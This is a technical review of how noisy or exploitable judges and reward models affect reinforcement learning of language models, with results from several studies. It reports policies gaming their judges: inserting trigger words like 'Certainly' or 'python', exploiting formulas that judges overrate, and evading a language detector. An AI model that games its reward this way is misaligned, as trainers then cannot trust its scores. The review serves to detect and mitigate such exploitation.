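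The usual check is how often the model ranks a test pair correctly, and swapping labels lowered this accuracy only slightly. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The margin, which is how far the preferred reply's score lies above the other's on average, fell much faster. It halved at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 32.6% for the larger one.

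GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a smaller margin is not in itself a problem. Changes in ranking are, and Wu found those too. With 10% of labels swapped, the small model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the same model trained on clean labels. With 30% swapped, it ranked 20% differently. Some of this difference might appear between any two training runs.

The noise also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels carry no information, but the rank correlation between length and score was still 0.39. Random errors in the labels thus caused a systematic error in the reward, which a policy can easily exploit by writing longer replies.

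Wu tested picking the best of up to 64 replies by the corrupted score, but did not train a policy. A clean reward model served as the gold judge, so the test inherits that model's bias toward longer replies. Selection raised the gold score by 0.335 with clean labels but not at all with half the labels swapped, even though the corrupted score kept rising as the number of replies to choose from increased.

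Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the model's preferences changed on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins changed preferences on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random did. People and judges are most likely to err on close pairs, so assuming that errors are equally likely on every pair probably understates the harm.

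### Correcting for known error rates

A builder who knows how often the judge errs in each direction can correct the average distortion mathematically. El Mansouri and colleagues do this in three steps.

1. Measure b, the share of bad responses that the judge accepts, and a, the share of good ones, on a labelled sample.
2. Replace each verdict r with (r − b)/J.
3. Subtract the group's mean, and either leave out the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise.

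For the judge that accepts 80% of good and 30% of bad responses, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6. The average reward then equals the true reward, which is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for a good response and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for a bad one.

The third step is necessary because shifting and rescaling all the rewards leaves ordinary GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the second step alone would have no effect. To estimate the clean standard deviation, El Mansouri and colleagues compute the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to the judge's errors. In a group where half the responses are good, the corrected rewards of the example judge have an average variance of 0.99. The errors account for 0.74, which leaves 0.25, the variance of the true rewards.

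They tested the method on grade-school mathematics with small models. Under GRPO, a judge with error rates of 20% and 10% reduced Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 78.4% to 75.7%. Correcting the rewards alone gave 75.4%, which confirms that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. Correcting the rewards and dividing by an estimate of the clean rewards' standard deviation gave 77.9%. With real reward models and no division by the standard deviation, accuracy rose by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of bad programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

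El Mansouri and colleagues used a single pair of error rates for all prompts, so in the version without division, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This never changes how the responses in a group rank. It strengthens the reward relative to the drift penalty, which a builder could do directly by changing the penalty or the learning rate. This may be why the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 68.5% in one noisy setting, above the 65.7% it reached with no noise at all. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest instead that the correction may act as regularization.

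Both versions need error rates that depend only on whether a response is good, hold for every prompt and stay constant as the policy changes. J must also be well above zero. If the judge accepts 50% of good responses and 40% of bad ones, an acceptance becomes 6 and a rejection −4, so each wrong verdict has a large effect. Zhu and Kang tried a related correction on their fixed wrong labels, and it brought no consistent improvement even though they supplied the true noise rate. A correction based on average error rates can't target the specific questions whose answer key is wrong.

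### Noise in graded scores

El Mansouri and colleagues count any numerical score above zero as an acceptance, which discards the difference between an adequate response and an excellent one. They leave a correction for graded scores to future work.

Some of the theory carries over if the judge's rating equals the true quality plus an error that averages zero. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the true differences intact, but the errors increase the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. If σ_comp² is the variance of true quality in the group and σ_judge² that of the errors, the average advantages shrink by the factor

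√(σ_comp² / (σ_comp² + σ_judge²))

In the earlier example of four responses with average ratings of 6, 7, 7 and 8, a quarter of the variance was real, so the factor is 0.5. Those ratings would provide about half the clean training signal, much as a judge with a J of 0.5 would.

Averaging several ratings of the same response divides the error variance by the number of ratings. Three calls per response would raise the factor in the example to 0.71, and nine would raise it to 0.87. Averaging doesn't require an estimate of the error rates, but it only reduces errors that differ from call to call. The same nine calls could instead provide single ratings on more prompts, where random errors also cancel, so repeated scoring makes most sense when new prompts or responses are expensive. Comparing a response with several fixed references averages errors in a similar way.

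### From code and mathematics to open-ended tasks

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a right answer. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Rad and colleagues leave creative writing with a language-model judge to future work, and Zhu and Kang did not test open-ended tasks either.

Plesner and colleagues compare unit tests to rubric criteria, which is probably the closest parallel and shows why open-ended tasks may tolerate less noise. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and the judge credits 80% of those a response meets and 30% of those it fails. Meeting one more criterion raises the expected reward by 0.05. For a response that meets six, random errors give the reward a standard deviation of about 0.13. Two decent pieces of advice may differ by a single criterion,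 whereas a program that works and one that doesn't differ by the whole range of the reward.

Random errors are also harder to isolate in open-ended work. An injected flip is independent of the text by design, but a real judge's mistake about a short story may come partly from chance and partly from the story's length, tone or subject. The formulas in this section apply only to the part due to chance.

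J can also change after the builder measures it. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, done outside training, in which a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Its J was therefore at most 0.68 on the weaker model's answers and at most 0.17 on the stronger model's, even if it accepted every correct answer. A policy may change in a similar way during training, so a builder who relies on J should measure it again on responses from later checkpoints.

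## Weak judges and errors the policy learns to exploit

Random errors keep the same rate throughout training, but an exploitable error becomes more frequent because training rewards the policy for triggering it. An exploitable error that affects 1% of responses at the start can therefore affect nearly all of them by the end.

### How training makes a rare error common

Suppose a judge accepts every response that contains a certain phrase and judges all others correctly. If 20% of the policy's responses are good, a response with the phrase earns a reward of 1 and one without it earns 0.2 on average, so GRPO reinforces the phrase. Assume for simplicity that each training step multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.05. A phrase that starts in 1% of responses then reaches half of them after about 94 steps and 99% after about 188. If good and bad responses contain it equally often, the judge's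 J falls from 0.99 to 0.01 over those 188 steps. A judge that accepts all good responses and a random fifth of bad ones keeps a J of 0.8 throughout, so a builder who compared the two judges by J before training would choose the one that ends up worse.

Once nearly every response contains the phrase, nearly every reward is 1, so the advantages vanish and the policy stops learning. The policy may also get worse, depending on what else changes in its responses when it writes the phrase.

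Egashira and colleagues produced both outcomes in arithmetic, where they could inject one error at a time into a perfect checker. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In each of 500 training steps, each model wrote four solutions to each of 64 new problems. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 other problems. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right when sampled at the training temperature.

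| Injected error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

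When rewarded for the keyword "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of a mostly sound solution, and its progress stalled. When rewarded for "python", it instead wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output with an arbitrary number in it. It had learned a whole style of answer associated with the word, which was useless for arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, the feature that sets off the error. They compute every response's advantage with the perfect checker and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. In a group of four with one correct answer, the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage in that group is +0.58. A positive value means responses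 with the trigger tend to be better than average.

Gupta and Joshi's review summarizes the result by saying that damage depends on the product of the conditional advantage and the trigger's initial frequency. The original paper names both factors but does not multiply them, and its examples show why the product alone is not enough to predict the damage. Each row below describes an OLMo3-7B policy trained with a checker that accepted any response containing the trigger phrase.

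| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread during training, and the policy plateaued. Of the two phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the more frequent one caused a collapse and the less frequent one did no harm. Egashira and colleagues explain that the correct part of the reward does not reinforce a phrase found mostly in bad solutions, so an uncommon phrase can disappear before the policy exploits it. The simple calculation with the 1.05 factor leaves out this effect.

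All 51 phrases in this experiment appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's responses, so the results provide little evidence about much rarer triggers. A trigger is harmless if the policy never produces it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote the trigger "python" in training and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Another experiment shows that a checker with fewer initial errors can do more damage. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. A second accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but it trained the worse policy, most clearly with OLMo. This is probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

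An unreliable trigger is harder to exploit. When "python" triggered the false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed considerably but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word.

Systematic rejections usually did less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo added repeated English words that misled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but neither gave normal answers in English. The policy could not avoid rejection when Yue and Vance's strict judge rejected correct answers about former states, because it had no alternative to those answers.

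Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one on some steps. Doing this on one step in ten removed most of the loss from errors that cause a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the trigger stayed in the responses. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so its steps gave no training signal, and the policy learned from the other steps. For open-ended tasks, people or a much better judge would have to take the place of the perfect checker, and using them on every second step would be expensive.

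### Small judges against a gold judge

Real judges make errors of their own, and nobody has a list of what triggers them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such judges by treating a large model's scores as the truth. This gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores.

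The non-reasoning judges have 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and output a score immediately. The reasoning judges have 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and write out their thinking first. They learned in two stages, first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Liu and colleagues used the judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The gold judge scored these policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

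After this preparation, the judges agreed much more with the gold judge on stored responses. The 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning judges, which had been large, became small.

In training, the non-reasoning judges all failed in the same way. Most policies eventually received scores close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge first rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither a larger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the original policy prevented the fall.

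The gold judge's scores for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to produce this improvement. Scores for policies trained with it fell, though less than for those trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
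|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 0.860 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.859 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.893 | Rose |

Here, a judge's agreement on stored responses predicts almost nothing about the policy trained with it. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge that did not had nearly the same agreement, yet their policies ended up at opposite extremes. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies exploited judges that imitated short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, more than judges that wrote about 200 tokens, and the best results came with about 980.

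However, the high gold scores came from a formula that judges overrate, not from good responses. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the policy used this formula consistently. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter the formula, without success.

The formula also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses in pairs, the same policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on them, nearly matching o3.

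One explanation is that the judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning also acquired its errors. A policy that learned to exploit those errors would then score well with the gold judge too. The other judges made different errors, so policies that exploited those errors lost points with the gold judge. On this reading, policies exploited every judge in the study, and the apparent successes were cases where the gold judge made the same errors as the judge used in training.

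### Story judges that are more accurate but train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite ranking in creative writing. Its gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as better. The judge gives its verdict without reasoning and agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

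The researchers used the gold judge's verdicts to train answer-only and reasoning judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the verdict directly, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded for reaching the same verdict after thinking. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories.

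Raychev and colleagues trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with online direct preference optimization (DPO). In this method, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other. The judge read each pair in both orders, and pairs were discarded if its two verdicts cancelled out. Raychev and colleagues saved stories from the policy every ten steps for about 460 steps, had the gold judge compare them, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

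In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating than the one trained by the reasoning judge. Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The largest lead was 302 points, for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The exception was the smallest policy, which peaked 35 points higher when trained by the reasoning judge. Five of the eight leads were clearly above zero when the comparisons were resampled, but resampling doesn't account for how a second training run might differ.

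Accuracy also did not predict which version of a single judge would train the best policy. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues similarly found that less accurate ratings can train better policies than more accurate true-or-false verdicts.

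The judge's size was a better guide. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1488 with an answer-only judge of its own size and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. For reasoning judges, the gain stopped at 8 billion parameters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also reports that policies exploit the weaker judges within a model family faster, and that results on policy size are less consistent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimized a reward model to about the same degree. Under Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320 and the smaller ones near the end of training.

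The gold judge's preference for policies trained with answer-only judges may not reflect better stories. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the answer-only story 42 times, which is consistent with no difference.

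### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies find that a judge's accuracy on stored responses poorly predicts how well it trains a policy. They reach different conclusions about whether a reasoning judge is worth the extra compute, but their designs also differ in several ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold judge | Reasons first | Answers at once |
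| Reasoning judges learned from | Gold judge's reasoning, then its scores | Gold judge's verdicts only |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Better-rated policies came from | Reasoning judges | Answer-only judges, 7 of 8 |

How the reasoning judges were trained probably explains much of the conflict. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, and policies exploited those judges about as much as the non-reasoning ones. The two studies therefore largely agree about judges trained this way. Reinforcement learning rewards the final verdict, so the judge's reasoning can include steps that work on the stored examples but fail on what the policy writes later. Raychev and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but only as a hypothesis.

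The format of the gold judge may matter as much. In each study, the winning judges had the same format as the gold judge that ranked the policies. If judges of one format share some preferences, a gold judge will overrate policies trained with judges of that format. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their inconclusive check with Qwen3-235B does not rule it out.

Training length could also contribute. Liu and colleagues' gold scores rose steeply only after step 700, and Raychev and colleagues' main comparison ended before that. They also ranked policies mainly by their peak, which hides any later decline, although their answer-only runs lost less after the peak than their reasoning runs did (an average of 60 points against 130).

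Pointwise scoring is an unlikely cause, because in a smaller test with pairwise judges, Liu and colleagues again saw the gold score rise with a reasoning judge and fall with a non-reasoning one. Neither study trained policies with both kinds of judge and ranked them with both kinds of gold judge, which would distinguish between most of these explanations.

### Three judges, similar policies

The choice of judge does not always matter this much. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy three times with the same prompts and rubrics, changing only the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then evaluated the results.

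| Judge used in training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

Graders checked 100 of the judges' verdicts and found that Qwen3-235B had wrongly credited 16 criteria and wrongly refused one, while Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly credited one and wrongly refused 18. GRPO largely cancels the effect of a judge's overall strictness, which may be one reason the policies came out alike.

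The rubrics are probably another. QUBRIC rewrites a vague prompt as a specific scenario and puts the knowledge needed for grading into each criterion. For example, a criterion might ask whether the response explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, so a judge only has to find that explanation in the response. If a criterion asks for a scientifically accurate explanation, the judge has to work out whether the explanation is accurate. Over 5,386 verdicts, other judges agreed more with Claude Sonnet 4 on criteria that included the needed knowledge (an average kappa of 0.72) than on criteria that didn't (0.61), although only 59 verdicts concerned the latter.

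This evidence applies to short training with fairly capable judges. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained for 60 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies needed hundreds of steps to learn what their reasoning judges overrated. The smallest judge Zhang, Feng and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest trained judge in either of the conflicting studies. The result supports using a cheaper judge with precise rubrics for a short run, but it provides little evidence about a 4-billion-parameter judge or a run of a thousand steps.

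### Making the judge answer first

On tasks with a definite answer, a change in procedure can remove most of a judge's exploitable errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play, where one model writes answers, judges them without an answer key and trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions without working through them first, which kept its accuracy low. Two rounds of training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

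Low accuracy leaves more room for this kind of inflation. If a share g of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and b of the wrong ones, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − g)·b − g·(1 − a)

The gap cannot exceed 1 − g, the share of wrong answers. When the same model reasoned before answering and got 84% right, the gap after training was only 0.09. A policy is therefore most at risk when it is trained on tasks near the limit of its ability.

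Telling the judge to recompute the answer hardly helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced this to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer throughout. This suggests that a judge tends to reproduce the solution it is shown unless it first commits to an answer of its own.

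The remedy works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If s is the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong, its false-positive rate is at most 1 − s. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%.

Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. It stopped the false improvement in this experiment, but the policy's accuracy still hardly changed.

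The procedure only works when two answers can be matched. Correct solutions to an arithmetic problem end in the same number, but two good short stories may have nothing in common. A judge that wrote its own story first could only check how closely the policy's story resembled it, and would penalize originality. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge might commit to a rubric or executable tests instead. A builder could also try the procedure on the parts of an open-ended response that have a definite answer, such as the maximum dose in a reply about a painkiller.

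The judge must also be able to solve the task. In a test without training, Zhou let judges choose among 16 programs for each problem and measured how far the judge's approval of the chosen programs exceeded their pass rate on hidden tests. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own program first, this excess fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, it rose from 59 to 64.

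### Keeping a judge's confidence honest as the policy changes

Another approach corrects the judge's confidence without changing how it judges. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the responses to which it assigns a 0.8 probability of being correct are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested whether a judge stays calibrated while a policy trains.

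Their judge, which has about 26 billion parameters, answers the question "is the final answer correct?" with a probability p and writes no text. They compute the reward in two steps. First, they ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. Then they adjust the probability with two numbers, α and β, fitted once on 1,024 labelled responses from other models:

r = σ(α·logit(p) + β)

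Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The two numbers stay fixed during training.

Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on mathematics for 100 steps with this reward raised its MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with an answer key raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards added only 0.65 points. Over the 25,600 solutions the policy wrote in training, the judge's stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 0.074 on average. The difference was 0.141 when the same underlying model was asked the ordinary way, with the same correction. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign that the policy exploited the reward.

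The judge became overconfident when training used only problems that the policy usually failed. It gave solutions an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still gained 1.9 points and finished at 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance.

Calibration is useful for monitoring, but it does not rule out exploitation. A judge that gave every response the same probability, equal to the policy's accuracy, would be perfectly calibrated but would give the policy nothing to learn from. A judge can also be calibrated on average and still overrate responses that follow one formula. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge, and they trained policies only on mathematics, for 100 steps. In open-ended tasks, the 1,024 labels would have to come from people, who may disagree about what counts as good.

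### Warning signs during training

The training record alone does not show whether a rising reward reflects better responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for the training process it models, that even the complete record does not help detect responses that pass the checker but fail the task. A builder needs evidence other than the reward, collected at regular intervals on the same held-out prompts.

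The clearest sign of exploitation is a training reward that keeps rising while the gold score falls. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses this test for counselling replies and creative writing, with an external benchmark in place of the gold judge. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The reward from Plesner and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge also kept rising after true performance had stopped improving. Saving checkpoints lets the builder go back to a version from before the decline.

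A rising gold score is weaker evidence, because the gold judge may miss the same errors as the training judge. Zhou found that a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the training loop accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before self-play and 77% after. The gold judge should therefore come from a different model family and use a different format. A sudden jump in score after hundreds of steps of slow improvement, as in Liu and colleagues' runs, is a reason for people to read the responses before trusting the gain.

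Responses often get longer when a policy exploits its judge, but the cause of a large increase needs checking. In the QUBRIC experiments, a policy trained on the original vague prompts went from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters per response and more than doubled its hedging language, while its reward on held-out prompts declined. Responses from the policy trained on the rewritten prompts also grew, from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, but its held-out reward rose. Length can also fall, so a large drop is worth checking too. In Zhou's work, wrongly accepted answers became shorter on average, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which half the runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

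Repeated formulas are easy to count. At each checkpoint, the builder can compute the share of responses that open with the same line and list the phrases that have become much more common since training began. To test a suspicious phrase, the builder can delete it from some responses, add it to some poor ones, and have the judge score each response with and without it. If adding the phrase raises the scores of poor responses, it is a trigger. *Evolving Penalties* uses a large model to search for such patterns automatically during training.

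Variety can fall while the gold score is still high, as it did when 94% of the stories had the same first line. The fall is easier to see among several responses to the same prompt, because responses to different prompts differ in subject anyway. If the rewards within each group also converge towards the maximum, the policy may have reached the stage where the judge accepts everything.

Some damage shows up only in measures that the reward doesn't include. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a shopping assistant with rubrics specific to each query, its average helpfulness score rose from 54.8 to 69.7, but repeated recommendations also rose from 2.8% to 13.2%, and invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults reduced these rates to 1.6% and 7.7%, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

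These checks have to run every time, because whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on chance. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with a Gemma model and the same settings. In three runs, the judge's approval rose by 16 to 21 percentage points without any gain in accuracy. In the other two, approval did not rise.

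## Scoring each response against a fixed reference set

A judge that compares a new response with several stored ones gives several verdicts on it instead of one, and random errors in those verdicts partly cancel. If the stored responses never change, they also give the trainer a fixed scale for measuring progress. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, collect several responses of varied quality to each training prompt, for example from both small and large models.
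2. Have the judge compare these responses with one another, rank them, and keep a selection that runs from poor to excellent. These are the anchors.
3. During training, have the judge compare each new response with every anchor for the same prompt, once in each order.
4. Use the response's win share as its reward.

*Tournament Style RL* trains policies this way and reports clearly better results than existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models. Blind human comparisons confirmed the improvement. The paper attributes it to the fixed references, which keep the scoring stable and make it far less sensitive to the judge's occasional mistakes. These effects are separate. With GRPO, a stable scale contributes little, and the protection against mistakes comes mainly from the number of verdicts.

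The second order in step 3 guards against position bias. Picking the order at random for each pair instead takes half as many judge calls, and position bias then acts as a random error that averages out over the anchors. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, uses this method.

Comparing every response with every anchor quickly becomes expensive. Lin and Lensenmayer compare a model's 70 translations with those of 20 anchor models, which takes 1,400 judgments and costs about $6.59 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. One pass over Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts produces about 320,000 responses. Comparing each with eight anchors, in both orders, would take 5.1 million judgments and cost about $24,000 at the same price per judgment.

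### What GRPO already removes

The judge's score for response i to a given prompt can be split into five parts:

s_i = q_i + c + p + b_i + e_i

Here q_i is the response's quality and c is a constant offset, the judge's general generosity or harshness. The prompt effect p raises or lowers every score for this prompt, b_i is the feature bias, such as extra credit for length, and e_i is the random error. Since c and p are the same for the whole group, they disappear when GRPO subtracts the group's mean (marked with a bar):

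s_i − s̄ = (q_i − q̄) + (b_i − b̄) + (e_i − ē)

Suppose the judge scores four responses 6, 7, 7 and 8 and scores an anchor 7. Subtracting the anchor's score leaves −1, 0, 0 and 1, which produce the same advantages as the original scores. If the judge rates the anchor again for every response, each difference also contains the random error in that anchor rating, which doubles the noise variance if all the ratings are equally noisy.

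A single anchor can still help if the training code processes the scores before GRPO subtracts the group mean. For example, if responses rated 8 or higher earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a generous judge may pass the whole group, and subtracting the mean afterwards cannot restore the lost differences. Differences are also lost at the top of a 10-point scale, where a judge that is two points too generous gives 10 to responses that deserve 9 or 10.

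In other cases, the benefit of anchors has to come from finer discrimination between responses or from averaging several verdicts.

| Part of the score | After GRPO subtracts the mean | With many anchors as well |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Kept | Kept |
| Constant offset | Removed | Removed |
| Prompt effect | Removed | Removed |
| Feature bias | Kept | Kept |
| Random error | Kept | Reduced |

### Comparing against rating

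A comparison can be more precise than a rating because the judge does not have to decide how many points a small fault is worth. Lin and Lensenmayer give the example of a translation with a misplaced comma and a few overly literal phrases. Any deduction would be arbitrary, but evaluators readily agree that a cleaner translation is better. Similarly, in *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues use tournaments among sampled responses because ratings within a group fall in such a narrow range that noise dominates.

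Lin and Lensenmayer found a wider gap between two models when comparing them with the 20 anchors than when rating them directly. When a judge rated 200 translations per model from 1 to 5, their company's Shisa V2 405B averaged 4.57 and GPT-4o averaged 4.55. In the anchor comparisons, Shisa won 81.5% and GPT-4o won 76.0%. The two tests used different texts and instructions, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

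Yagubyan's repeated tests also allow a rough comparison of how consistent ratings and pairwise verdicts are, though not of how accurate they are. The noise in ratings exceeded the average gap between two responses. For a pair with that gap, rating each response once would reproduce the order of their long-run averages only 59% or 66% of the time, depending on the judge. A single pairwise verdict matched the majority verdict for its pair about 86% of the time.

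### How averaging over anchors works

Suppose response A is truly better than six of eight anchors and response B is better than four. The judge flips each verdict independently with a probability of 20%. The expected numbers of wins are

A: 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.2

B: 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.0

Each verdict has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference between the two win counts depends on 16 verdicts, so its variance is 2.56 and its standard deviation is 1.6. Under a normal approximation, A leads with probability Φ(1.2 / 1.6) ≈ 0.77, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an exact calculation, A is ahead 68% of the time, tied 18% and behind 14%, which also gives 0.77 if ties count as half.

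With 32 anchors in the same proportions, the expected wins are 20.8 and 16.0, and the standard deviation of the difference is 3.2. A then leads with probability Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93. Quadrupling the number of anchors quadruples the expected lead but only doubles its standard deviation.

Only two of the original eight anchors separate A from B, because A beats them and B does not. The other six add only noise. Using just the two that separate them would rank the responses correctly 90% of the time, counting ties as half, so a few well-placed anchors can work better than a larger set. At the same flip rate, one direct comparison of A with B would be right 80% of the time. In practice, judges flip less often when one response is clearly better, so distant anchors add less noise than this example assumes, and close comparisons add more.

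The example also assumes that the errors are independent, but every comparison involves the same response. If the judge misses a factual mistake in A when comparing it with one anchor, it may miss that mistake every time. Suppose the errors in any two verdicts on the same response have a correlation of 0.1. With 32 anchors, the probability that A leads falls from 0.93 to about 0.77, and it stays near 0.80 even with an unlimited number of anchors.

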